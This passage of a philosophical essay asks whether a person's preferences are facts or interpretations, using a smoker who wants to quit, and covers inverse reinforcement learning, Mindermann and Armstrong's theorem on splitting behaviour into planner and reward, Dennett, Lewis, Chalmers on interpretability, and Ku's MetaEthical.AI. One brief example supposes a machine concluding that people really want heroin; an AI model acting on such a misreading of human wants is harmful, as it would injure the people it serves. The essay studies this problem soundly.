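False feedback is perhaps the best test of whether people construct their preferences as they choose. A person with a strong standing preference should notice that her answer has been swapped, or at least return to her old choice later, while a person who builds on her last answer should follow the false one. The participants at Lund mostly followed the false answer, but they were judging strangers' faces. We could learn more from an experiment on something they cared about and had thought about for years. If researchers could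 trick the smoker into believing that she had chosen cigarettes over her daughter's company, and she then went on choosing them, Chater's view would be much easier to accept.

### Definite once formed

People could construct their preferences without interpretivism being true, because interpretivism is a view about what having a preference consists in, not about when it begins. A committee may have no view on a new bridge until it votes, and the result may depend on the order in which the chair takes the amendments. Once it has voted, there is a fact about what it decided, which a journalist could get wrong. Similarly, a student who marks his preference for the safe bet as very strong may be in a definite state that causes him to choose that bet and that a good enough brain scan could detect. A realist can accept that he wasn't in that state a minute earlier and won't be in it after an hour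 of other work.

The experiments threaten the idea that one standing ranking lies behind all of a person's answers, which is a problem for both realists and interpretivists. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that when he priced a bet he hadn't been thinking about the odds of winning it, though he cared about them. For Hausman, a preference has to take account of everything that matters to the person, so the student's price didn't express one. Among the interpretivists, Davidson needs a largely consistent ranking to begin interpreting anyone. The experiments are less of a problem for Dennett, because the shortest good description of the students might be that they look at the odds when they choose and at the prize when they set a price. That is a real pattern by his test, but we can't tell from it which bet they prefer.

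When the smoker's friend asks her what she wants, the question may influence her answer. Dennett's point that language makes people's wants more exact than they were also applies to rankings. If she had no ranking before she was asked, her answer may be true when she gives it without being evidence of what she wanted last week.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists accept the experiments but still hope to find out what people truly prefer. They try to identify the mistakes in someone's choices and work out what she would have chosen without them. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this method preference purification. They argue that it relies on a picture of a person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences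 when she chooses.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that nobody has given a psychological account of this inner agent or explained why its preferences would be consistent. They discuss a man in a cafeteria who tends to take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Economists usually suppose that he has a true preference between the two and that the display causes him to choose against it. But if he had unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, and the same feelings as now, he might notice that he feels more like cake when it is in front of him, and take it for that reason. He would know all the facts and make no error of reasoning, but his choice would depend on the display just as much.

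This is a strong objection to assuming that purification must end in a single ranking, but it is weaker where the mistake is easy to identify. If the smoker buys a packet of tobacco believing that it is herbal, we can say that the purchase misrepresents what she wanted without imagining a rational agent inside her. In *On the Econ Within* (2016), Hausman similarly replied that economists can correct for particular errors without believing in any such agent.

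In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a way to judge what is better for a person without assuming that she has an inner price for it. They treat one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, in any of the situations that we decide to include. Suppose a student would buy a keyboard for $10 whatever her social security number, would never buy it for $60, and at prices in between would buy it only if the number's digits were high. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that she is better off with the keyboard than with $10, and better off with $60 than with the keyboard. For sums in between, her choices don't settle which is better. The method works equally well whether she already had her preferences or constructs them when she chooses.

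Because of this caution, the method may give little guidance in the cases where people most want an answer. The smoker buys cigarettes at the counter and signs up for a course at the clinic. If both situations count, the method ranks neither smoking nor quitting as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow us to leave out a situation in which she misunderstood her options, but she knows what cigarettes are and what they do. To discard the purchases, the friend would have to show that giving in to a craving is a kind of mistake, which her choices alone can't establish.

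## Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes

Like the smoker's friend, researchers who want machines to learn human values have to decide which of a person's actions serve her goals and which are mistakes. Their usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people do and works back to the reward they seem to be pursuing.

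Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh distance against factors such as traffic, hills and scenery. The estimate improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Planners and rewards

A machine could copy what people do, but if it copied the smoker, it would buy cigarettes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers often prefer to learn the reward because they want a machine that can do better than people or cope with situations nobody has shown it.

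Most versions of the method assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes on 90 mornings out of 100. The odds are 9 to 1, so under this model buying is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than not buying. The noise accounts for occasional slips, but if she makes the same mistake every morning, the model treats it as something she values.

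To avoid this, a machine has to learn both a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the person wants. The planner, as Mindermann and Armstrong call it, turns a reward into behaviour and includes all her biases, lapses and false beliefs. Her policy is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit her if the planner, given that reward, produces her policy.

### Cake and salad

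Suppose someone always takes cake when she could have had salad. Here are three ways to split her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What she takes | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Perverse: takes whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

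All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have different implications for how to please her. The indifferent planner would also fit if the reward were 0 for cake and 1 for salad. She would then want to eat salad but never be able to resist cake, which is roughly what the smoker's mother believes about the smoker and cigarettes.

Mindermann and Armstrong's first result generalises this example. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to take a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. So no policy has a unique split, and without some assumption about the planner, a person's behaviour does not rule out any reward. More observations would not help, because the result holds even if the machine knows what she would do in every situation.

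A machine that doesn't know what a person wants can serve them very badly. Suppose rewards can run from −1 to 1, and a machine serves cake to someone for whom cake is worth −1 and salad 1. It falls short of the best result by 2, the largest possible shortfall. If it tosses a coin between cake and salad, its average shortfall is never more than 1, but no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever a machine does, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

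### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit all their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's second result is that we can't pick out the split we want this way, even though the perverse planner looks like an unnecessary complication. They measure a split's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Their argument compares the lengths of programs. Suppose the shortest program that produces the smoker's policy is a million bits long. No split can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward produces her policy, so a much shorter split would give us a shorter program for the policy. But some odd splits are hardly any longer. To describe the indifferent planner, we add an instruction to the million-bit program to follow it whatever the reward is. We then set every reward to 0. These two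 additions might take 200 bits.

We can describe a competent planner almost as briefly by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. That seems natural when someone eats cake, but applied to a whole life it implies that the smoker wanted to lose her keys on Tuesday. Reversing the signs gives a perverse planner with a description of about the same length. All three splits are therefore among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

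The sign reversal also works on the split we would consider sensible. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner treat high numbers as low ones, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. A program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person wants what we think she wants or the opposite.

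The remaining step is to show that the sensible split is much longer than the odd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A sensible split has to contain a lot of information about mistakes. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, it would have to state how much of each student's offer for the chocolates came from the digits and how much from liking chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a full account of the smoker's mistakes adds 10,000 bits to her policy, the sensible split is 9,800 bits longer than the indifferent one. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into credences, each extra bit halves the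 credence, so even 50 extra bits would make a split about a thousand trillion times less likely.

This depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible split. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

### The comparison with physics

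Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, objects that the same argument would show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. We could say that the universe began as a void and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens, or we could put the whole of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Either account adds little complexity to the shortest description of history, just as Mindermann and Armstrong's odd splits add little to the policy.

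Kokotajlo's more specific objection is to the conjecture. The sensible split is complicated, but there may be nothing simpler that produces the same behaviour. For example, the shortest program that prints the first billion digits of pi calculates pi. A program that printed the digits from a list would first need the list, and the shortest way to produce it is to include the program that calculates pi. Similarly, the shortest program for the smoker's policy might contain her real goals and her real mistakes. The indifferent planner would then have to include that whole program and add 200 bits, so the sensible split would be shorter.

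Armstrong replies that a sensible split, unlike the policy, gives us a measure of how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. If we could calculate that measure from her policy in some simple way, the description of the sensible split might be no longer than that of the policy. But nobody has found such a way, which he takes as evidence that there isn't one.

This reply supports the conjecture but doesn't establish it. The answer depends partly on how people work. If the smoker's brain contains something like a goal and a separate process that pursues it badly, Kokotajlo's suggestion is quite plausible. If Hayden and Niv are right that people can choose without representing values at all, the shortest program for her behaviour may not contain a goal. Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity isn't enough, though he points out that people use it to judge motives. If a man says he cares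 about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching, we could credit him with real concern and a long list of excuses, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the conjecture, the reversal of signs remains. He is right that a similar trick is possible in physics. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout their theories without changing their predictions, and the swap would do no harm. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either that theory or general relativity to put a satellite into orbit. With preferences, however, two explanations that make identical predictions can lead a machine to do very different things for the same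 person. Someone discussing Armstrong's example imagines a machine that decides that people really want heroin, since those who try it tend to want more, and that they are making a mistake by not trying it.

### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation of behaviour could establish. One might be that people rarely choose what they most dislike, which would rule out the perverse planner. Another might be that a choice someone regrets every time is probably a mistake. Armstrong accepts that a couple of these assumptions would remove the three odd splits, but he thinks splits nearly as odd would take their place until we had added many more assumptions.

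People must already share such assumptions, because they largely agree about what others want. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong shows how easily programmers overlook this. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait, which he roughly defines as something people are likely to click on but don't really want to see. The programmers label some examples, train a program to find more, and correct it when it removes a post they think is obviously fine. Each correction depends on their own view of what users want, though they may believe they are fixing bugs. If they were labelling photographs of dogs, they could appeal to a more or less objective definition of a dog. This approach works fairly well for clickbait because programmers and users mostly agree about what users want, and it is likely to fail where they disagree.

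Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits loosely at best, because whether the smoker wants to quit, unlike whether she ought to, seems to be a question about what she is like. It would need a normative answer only if there were no fact about what she wants apart from the assumptions we use to interpret her.

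### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong does think there is no such fact. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that having certain preferences is an interpretation of an agent, chosen by an observer for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. He borrows the idea from Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett's observer attributes desires to predict behaviour, while Armstrong's wants to know which desires to satisfy. This difference matters because, as in the cake example, explanations that predict behaviour equally well can have different implications for which dessert would satisfy the person.

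Armstrong explains why preferences nevertheless seem like facts. People have evolved an ability to imagine being someone else, and their automatic use of it makes some explanations feel simple when they are not. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning to people who already understood anger, though a full description of an angry god would be far more complex than the laws of electromagnetism. A machine without this ability could therefore predict everything people do and conclude that they are always perfectly rational, and Armstrong says that it "would not be wrong".

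He was replying to a commenter called Veedrac, who thinks the theorem is about models of people and has little bearing on people themselves. Veedrac imagines a chess program that gives each position a score and looks for the highest. If we reverse the scores and have the program look for the lowest, Mindermann and Armstrong would call it perverse. Suppose we then run the perverse program on a computer that represents positive and negative numbers the other way round. The same wires light up in the same pattern as when the original program ran on the original computer, so the difference between the competent program and the perverse one must lie in how we describe the machine.

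Veedrac makes a similar point by comparing preferences to temperature. We can assign almost any number to a given temperature, and even make the numbers fall as things get hotter, but we can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. Similarly, there are many numerical models of what a person prefers, but she does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and anyone who denies it is factually wrong.

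Armstrong answers that a generic outside observer would not describe people as objectively having any specific set of preferences. This doesn't trouble him much, because people can use empathy and reflection to work out preferences in a subjective sense. He thinks that is enough, provided we can get a machine to interpret us as we interpret each other. Veedrac then asks whether an observer who fully understood conscious experience would still find no preferences, since there seems to be an objective sense in which people like some things more than others.

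Veedrac's comparison is a good answer to the reversal of signs. Pointing to a fire settles which end of a temperature scale is hot, and pointing to a few clear cases, such as eating when she is hungry and burning her hand, could settle which end of a person's scale is good. But these cases don't settle whether the smoker's purchases are mistakes, because two interpretations of the smoker can agree about food and burns and still disagree about cigarettes. Two ordinary thermometers that give the same readings for ice and boiling water, by contrast, will also give similar readings for a bath.

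### From behaviour to all the facts

The theorem shows that behaviour underdetermines what a person wants, even if we include everything she would do in situations she never meets, but it doesn't show that what she wants is indeterminate. It uses only facts about her policy, and it tests only one rule for choosing between interpretations, which is simplicity. A realist can accept the whole proof and still say that the smoker ranks quitting above smoking, and that this ranking is in her head, which a machine given only her behaviour can't observe.

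An interpretivist doesn't have to accept indeterminacy either. Lewis's principle of charity, which tells us to assume that Karl has roughly our values, rules out both the perverse planner and the zero reward. Armstrong would call charity a normative assumption. He and Lewis agree that an interpreter needs some such assumption, but Lewis thinks it is part of what "desire" means, and so helps determine what Karl wants, while Armstrong thinks human observers just happen to share it. The theorem doesn't favour either view.

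The theorem implies indeterminacy only if no other facts, including those about a person's inner workings, determine which split is correct. Armstrong offers some support for this premise in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. He describes an agent called H whose entire program is to press one button until someone outside operates a switch, then press a second button until the switch moves again. Even though we know everything about how H works, we can't say whether H wants to press the first button and the switch interferes with it, or H wants to press whichever button the switch selects.

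But H is so simple that the lack of an answer is no surprise. Dennett thought much the same of a thermostat, and he expected rival interpretations to become rarer as a system became more complex. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong discussed a slightly richer agent, in which one component holds knowledge, another holds preferences, and both affect its choice of action. He said that if someone erased the labels, we might not be able to tell which component was which. Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, asked whether a preference should be more than just something in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion. He added that each fact we learn about an agent's structure eliminates many interpretations, though the simple structure he had assumed left far too many. This claim is weaker than the premise he needs, because it leaves open how many interpretations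 would survive if we knew much more.

### Mathematical versions of the intentional stance

Armstrong's theorem keeps the person's surroundings fixed and varies only her planner and her reward. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the interpreter vary the person's beliefs as well. They describe a system only by how it responds to what it senses. An interpretation is an imaginary environment that includes a goal, which the system may or may not achieve at each step. The environment represents what the system believes about its surroundings. An interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment.

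Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever a lectern does, then standing still is as good a strategy as any. A system passes a more demanding test if its behaviour is the only best strategy for some goal and environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems which pass are exactly the deterministic ones, whose behaviour never depends on chance, so the test doesn't single out real agents. We can interpret any deterministic system by supposing it believes that it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. On this interpretation, the woman who always takes cake believes that she would lose all hope of success if she ever took salad.

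Jeffrey's and Bolker's formulas describe all the readings that fit a sufficiently rich ranking. McGregor and colleagues found no such simple relation between their interpretations, which can differ greatly in kind. They also show that an interpretation can tie beliefs closely to goals. Suppose a woman has posted a job application and thinks it 90% likely to have arrived. If it did arrive, she needs to do nothing more, and if it didn't, she can still apply by telephone. She telephones, acting as if the application were lost, because that is the only case in which the call matters. Someone who saw only the call might conclude that she is certain it is lost. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, if an interpretation fits a system now, updating the beliefs as though the system had not yet succeeded always gives an interpretation that fits at the next step.

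This is a formal counterpart of Dennett's view that taking the intentional stance is optional, but it leaves out his test of how much an interpretation helps with prediction. McGregor and colleagues admit they can't yet say which permissible interpretations are better, though they suspect the answer will involve limits on memory and computation. Dennett would reject the woman's supposed fear of salad for the same reason he rejected the lectern's love of its place. The mathematics therefore confirms that being permissible is a very weak requirement, but it doesn't show that many interpretations would survive a stronger one.

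### When a reward becomes unique

Economists and computer scientists have since worked out in some detail what we can learn from a person's behaviour if we assume a particular planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a general way to state such results, which is to list, for each planner, the changes to a reward that would leave the person's behaviour the same. The shorter the list, the more we can learn about what she wants.

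Even with a fixed planner of the standard kind, the list is not empty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the main result, which is that behaviour leaves the reward open up to a quantity attached to each situation. If r is the reward for taking action a in situation s, β is the factor by which the person discounts the next step, and h is any function that gives a number to each situation, then the reward

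r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r.

Suppose the smoker discounts each step by 10%, so β is 0.9, and let h be 10 at a clinic and 0 everywhere else. The new reward gives her an extra 9 for taking the bus to the clinic and takes away 10 when she acts there at the next step. At the bus stop, losing 10 at the next step is as bad as losing 9 now, so the two changes cancel out. She makes the same trips to the clinic whether she enjoys the journey more and the visit less, or the reverse.

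The difference shows if circumstances change. Suppose half the buses break down before they reach the clinic. If we keep the new reward as it was, she still gets the extra 9 whenever she boards, but she loses 10 only half the time. The new reward now makes the journey worth 4.5 more than the old one does, so the two predict different choices. Rawat and Rust explain that if researchers observe someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, they can recover the reward completely except for a constant. They can also do so if they already know the reward for one action in every situation, though an error in that reward would distort the rest without making the model fit the observed behaviour any worse.

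These results all assume the planner, so none of them gives a unique split of behaviour into a planner and a reward. If the smoker's purchases are lapses, a model that treats her as rational will infer a definite but wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore studies both how much each planner leaves the reward undetermined and what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. Observing her in more environments can't correct the mistake, since a planner that ignores the reward can fit her behaviour in all of them.

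Researchers can also assume the reward and infer a person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions, researchers can then infer from the direction of each serve what the player believes about her chances. The assumed reward is reasonable for a professional in the middle of a match, but nobody can assume the smoker's reward in the same way, because her reward is what her friend is trying to find out.

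## Whether complete knowledge of the brain would settle the matter

So far, the smoker's friend has had only the smoker's purchases, promises and regrets to go on. Suppose a laboratory now gives the friend a complete record of the smoker's brain, showing the state of every neuron and how each would respond to any change in the others. If interpretivism implies that brain science cannot discover what a person wants, the friend will still be unable to tell whether the smoker would rather quit.

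### The argument in three lines

The reasoning behind this claim goes as follows:

1. What a person wants is whatever the best interpretation of her says she wants.
2. Several interpretations of her are equally good on all the admitted facts, and they disagree about what she wants.
3. So nothing, including data about her brain, makes one of them the correct one.

The conclusion follows. If facts about her brain are among the admitted facts, the interpreter has already counted them and the interpretations are still tied. If they are not, they don't affect which interpretation is best, and so they don't affect what she wants.

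Premise 1 is interpretivism itself, the view that there is nothing behind the best interpretation for a scanner to find. This alone doesn't show that a scan would be useless, because it leaves open how many interpretations are best. Byrne quotes Davidson's remark that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". An interpreter who learned all of it might well end up with a single interpretation.

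Similarly, winning a swimming race is just finishing first by the rules, and there is no further fact about who really won. Nearly every race still has one winner, and when two swimmers seem to touch the wall together, an electronic timer can usually show who touched first.

The argument therefore depends on premise 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a very strong version, on which there can never be a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. The smoker's case requires only a tie between two interpretations that disagree about quitting. Whether such a tie is plausible depends on what the interpreter does with facts about the smoker's brain. An interpreter could leave them out, count all of them, or know them but treat them as noise. Swimming officials could likewise ban the timer, accept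 every digit it displays, or round its readings to the nearest hundredth of a second.

### Leaving the brain out

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has to work from behaviour alone, while Lewis's has all the physical facts. If only behaviour counts, brain data cannot help us choose between two interpretations that both fit everything the smoker does and would do.

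Brain data could still remove much of the friend's uncertainty, because the friend knows very little about what she would do. For example, if she has given up all hope of quitting, the friend could work out from the complete record whether she would take a pill that she knew would cure her. An interpretivist who admits dispositions has to accept this as relevant, because it is a fact about her dispositions. The scan is then evidence of behaviour that nobody has had the chance to see, much as her diary might be. It could break any tie except one that remains after we have counted all her dispositions.

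It is also hard to see why facts about the brain should not count. According to Byrne, Quine argued that a person's behavioural dispositions don't determine what her words mean, and that nothing else could determine it, so there are no facts about meaning. Byrne observes that this argument would be the same if the translator were God. He traces the assumption that nothing else could determine meaning to verificationism, roughly the doctrine that a claim means nothing beyond what could confirm it. Few people who are not already drawn to verificationism will share the assumption.

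Davidson's reason was that language is essentially public. As Byrne reconstructs the argument, people can learn any language by observing a speaker's behaviour, so behaviour must determine meaning. Byrne rejects the last step, because we have learned a great deal about the world from evidence that didn't determine it. For example, a detective can learn from a footprint that the gardener was in the room, even though somebody else could have worn the gardener's boots.

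The argument would be weaker still if we applied it to wants. Perhaps other people must be able to learn any language, but it doesn't follow that they must be able to detect every wish. Chalmers reports that programmes restricted to behaviour have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's.

### Counting every physical fact

Lewis allows all the physical facts about a person as evidence, so on his view, brain data can break a tie between readings. For example, the mild and severe readings of the smoker both fit her whole ranking. Suppose neuroscientists found a signal that grows, in people generally, in proportion to how likely they think an outcome is. If the smoker's signal were equally strong for quitting and for going on smoking, it would favour the severe reading, on which she thinks the two equally likely.

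However, the neuroscientists would first have to establish that the signal correlates with credence. They could not do this from people's rankings of propositions alone, because the formulas that turn the mild reading into the severe one also apply to other people's rankings. They would need cases in which they already knew the credence, which Lewis's principle of charity supplies. A person who has seen a coin land heads about half the time, and knows nothing else about it, ought to have a credence of about 1/2 in heads, so we interpret her as having it. The brain data can decide between the two readings only because a rule of interpretation has already connected the signal with a state of mind.

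Under Lewis's policy, premise 2 means that all the physical facts about the smoker together, including her history and how her brain compares with other people's, leave two interpretations tied. This is a much stronger claim, and nobody has shown that it holds for the wants of any actual person. The theorems about planners and rewards don't show it, since they use only facts about behaviour. Lewis expected ties only where every interpretation has to compromise between his constraints, as may happen with the smoker. If two interpretations of her do tie, more brain data could not help, since the interpreter already has all of it.

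### Two smokers alike in every particle

A tie of this kind might seem to mean that the smoker's preferences are not determined by her brain. Byrne considers this worry in a footnote about belief. He imagines two physically identical people in physically identical surroundings. If it is indeterminate whether they have a certain belief, it may seem that an interpreter could attribute the belief to one and not to the other. The two would then differ mentally but not physically.

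Byrne answers that the interpreter may not treat exact doubles differently. For each of them, the right verdict is that it is indeterminate whether he has the belief. Similarly, if it is indeterminate whether the smoker would rather quit, it is also indeterminate for her exact double. The physical facts settle everything there is to settle about what the two smokers want, including that neither has a definite ranking. In the same way, two identical paint samples midway between red and orange are not definitely red, but their colour still depends on the paint.

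If the two interpretations really are tied, and the friend has the complete record and knows how to interpret it, the friend would know that the question of what she wants has no answer. It would be misleading to call the friend uncertain, just as it would be misleading to say that someone who has studied the paint in good light and knows how people use the word "red" needs more information. The friend would still have to decide whether to hide the cigarettes.

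So even if both premises are true, brain data could still make the friend less unsure. Without the record, the friend can't tell whether she would rather quit, would rather smoke, or has no definite ranking. The record could rule out the first two.

### Treating the details as noise

Dennett would allow the friend to know everything about the smoker's brain, but he would not count most of it as evidence of what she wants. He says the patterns we find with the intentional strategy absorb physical variations "that might as well be considered random". If two interpretations of the smoker are equally good at the level of these patterns, the details of her neurons do not break the tie. The friend might use those details to predict tomorrow's purchase better than either interpretation could, just as a closer look at Ella might have revealed what she was about to do. But Dennett would not count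 that prediction in favour of whichever interpretation happened to agree with it.

He adds that cultures with different interests might attribute quite different desires to the same person. How well each set of attributions predicted her behavior would be a matter of fact, and more than one pattern could be present at once. He expects such cases to be rare among human beings, though he never rules them out in principle.

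Dennett separates two empirical claims that he thinks people often confuse. The first is that behaviour contains real patterns describable in terms of beliefs and desires, which he regards as beyond serious doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces them. He takes the second claim seriously because a small increase in what a system can do, such as recognising 10% more words, tends to make its insides many times more complicated. The brain handles an enormous range of tasks in a limited space, so it must have an economical system of representation, and our only model for one is a human language. Dennett thinks some version of this idea will prove correct, but he insists that it could be false without casting doubt on the patterns in behaviour.

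Suppose scientists find a state in the smoker's brain that seems to match "I would rather quit", and none that matches "I would rather smoke". On Dennett's view, this would not by itself show that the friend is right to think the smoker would rather quit. He holds that an inner state represents something only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that the intentional strategy already predicts, so we interpret the person first and label her inner states afterwards. The tobacconist, who thinks the smoker would rather smoke, could label the same state a wish to please her doctor.

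But the tobacconist's labels might fit badly. If the state guided her plans when she was alone, and still did after she changed doctors, he would have to keep adding exceptions. Most of these facts are about what she does or would do, so by Dennett's own test they would count against his labels.

Treating brain facts as noise is more convincing for some facts than for others. Swimming officials can sensibly ignore a difference of a thousandth of a second, because it may come from the pool and not the swimmers. It seems equally sensible to ignore which of two neurons fired a moment earlier. But the friend would have good reason to count a state that has shaped the smoker's plans for years. Dennett and Lewis would then disagree mainly about states that never affect what a person does and never would, such as the injured smoker's wish to quit.

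### Systems that are open to inspection

Nobody has a complete record of a human brain, but Chalmers points out that researchers come much closer with artificial neural networks. They have access to a network's structure, all its connection strengths and its activity at each moment, and they can run it under whatever conditions they like. He uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to work out a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes from such facts, which is Lewis's problem with computational facts in place of physical ones.

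The aim is to produce what Chalmers calls a thought log. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning the game, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then a goal of making that move. The log has to distinguish attitudes as well as topics, because an AI system that represents a war might believe that the war has started or have the war as its goal, and the difference matters a great deal.

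Producing such a log would require both access to the network and a psychosemantic theory, which gives the conditions under which an inner state has a certain content. Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of this kind. He thinks that if we had one, along with complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings, we should be able to derive the system's attitudes. Even then, he says, we might be unable to discover an attitude that depended on whether a certain program eventually stops, because no general method can determine this for every program.

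One of Chalmers's examples shows how much easier it is to find something like a belief than something like a desire. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position of the tiles from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that the probe's output for a particular square changed from a black tile to a white one, the network began to choose moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But they had to know where the tiles were to train the probe, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to do the same for goals without independent information about what the system's goals are. The friend would face this problem with the smoker. We can check a probe's output for a tile by looking at the board, but we have nothing comparable to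 look at when labelling brain scans with what people truly want. Researchers who look for value in the brain face a similar difficulty.

Psychosemantic theories tend to rely on two sorts of principle. On the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a neuron that fires in the presence of edges represents edges. On the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception, and that theories based on use do better with abstract concepts but often leave many indeterminacies. Desire is usually explained by use. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. If Chalmers is right, we should expect indeterminacy about a system's goals even when we can inspect its every connection. He was writing in early 2025 and expected the project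 to take decades.

### Ku's procedure for reading values from a brain

The philosopher June Ku has proposed a procedure, called MetaEthical.AI, that would derive a set of values from a complete record of a brain. It is meant to give an AI system a goal that reflects what people value. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Under these assumptions no evidence is missing, so any remaining gap must come from the procedure's rules or from the facts themselves.

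Ku wrote the theory as a computer program, mainly to avoid vagueness, and gave an outline of it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Applied to the smoker, the main steps are these:

1. Take the causal model of her brain, which includes how it would respond to every possible input.
2. Consider the possible decision algorithms, which describe an agent in terms of credences and preferences instead of neurons.
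3. Keep only those that match the causal structure of her brain.
4. Choose the one that best satisfies several further criteria. It should compress the workings of her brain, have coherent credences, pursue its preferences rationally, and explain as much as possible.
5. Work out what its thoughts are about, starting with sensations that refer to themselves and building up to contents such as "the cause of this sensation".
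6. Simulate the ways she might develop from here, and combine the preferences of these future versions of her into a single set of values.

The matching requirement in step 3 is strict. Suppose that when the smoker passes a shop, her brain is in state A, which leads to state B a second later. We translate A as wanting a cigarette and expecting to fail if she tries to abstain, and B as deciding to buy a packet. We can get from A to a decision either by letting the brain run and translating the result, or by translating A first and then running the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same decision for every state her brain could be in.

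Step 4 rules out some of the strange splits between planners and rewards, such as the one with the perverse planner, which doesn't pursue its preferences rationally. Ku seems to have coherence and rationality in mind when calling the chosen algorithm the most charitable one.

### Where the weights come in

An algorithm can do well on one of Ku's criteria and badly on another, so "best" has a definite meaning only once we have decided how much each criterion counts. Suppose two algorithms both match the structure of the smoker's brain and are equally good except in two respects. The contented algorithm ranks smoking first and treats her regrets as passing moods. The divided algorithm ranks quitting first but includes a craving that often interrupts her plans. The contented algorithm is more rational, since she acts on its ranking every day. The divided one explains more, since it also accounts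 for her regrets and her abandoned attempts. With invented scores out of 10, the choice between them might look like this:

| | Contented: ranks smoking first | Divided: ranks quitting first |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 9 | 6 |
| How much it explains | 6 | 8 |
| Total if each counts for half | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Total if rationality counts for 30% | 6.9 | 7.4 |

If rationality counts for exactly 40%, both algorithms score 7.2. She is interpreted as preferring to smoke if the weight is higher and to quit if it is lower. The facts about her brain are the same in every case, so two weightings can attribute different values to one brain.

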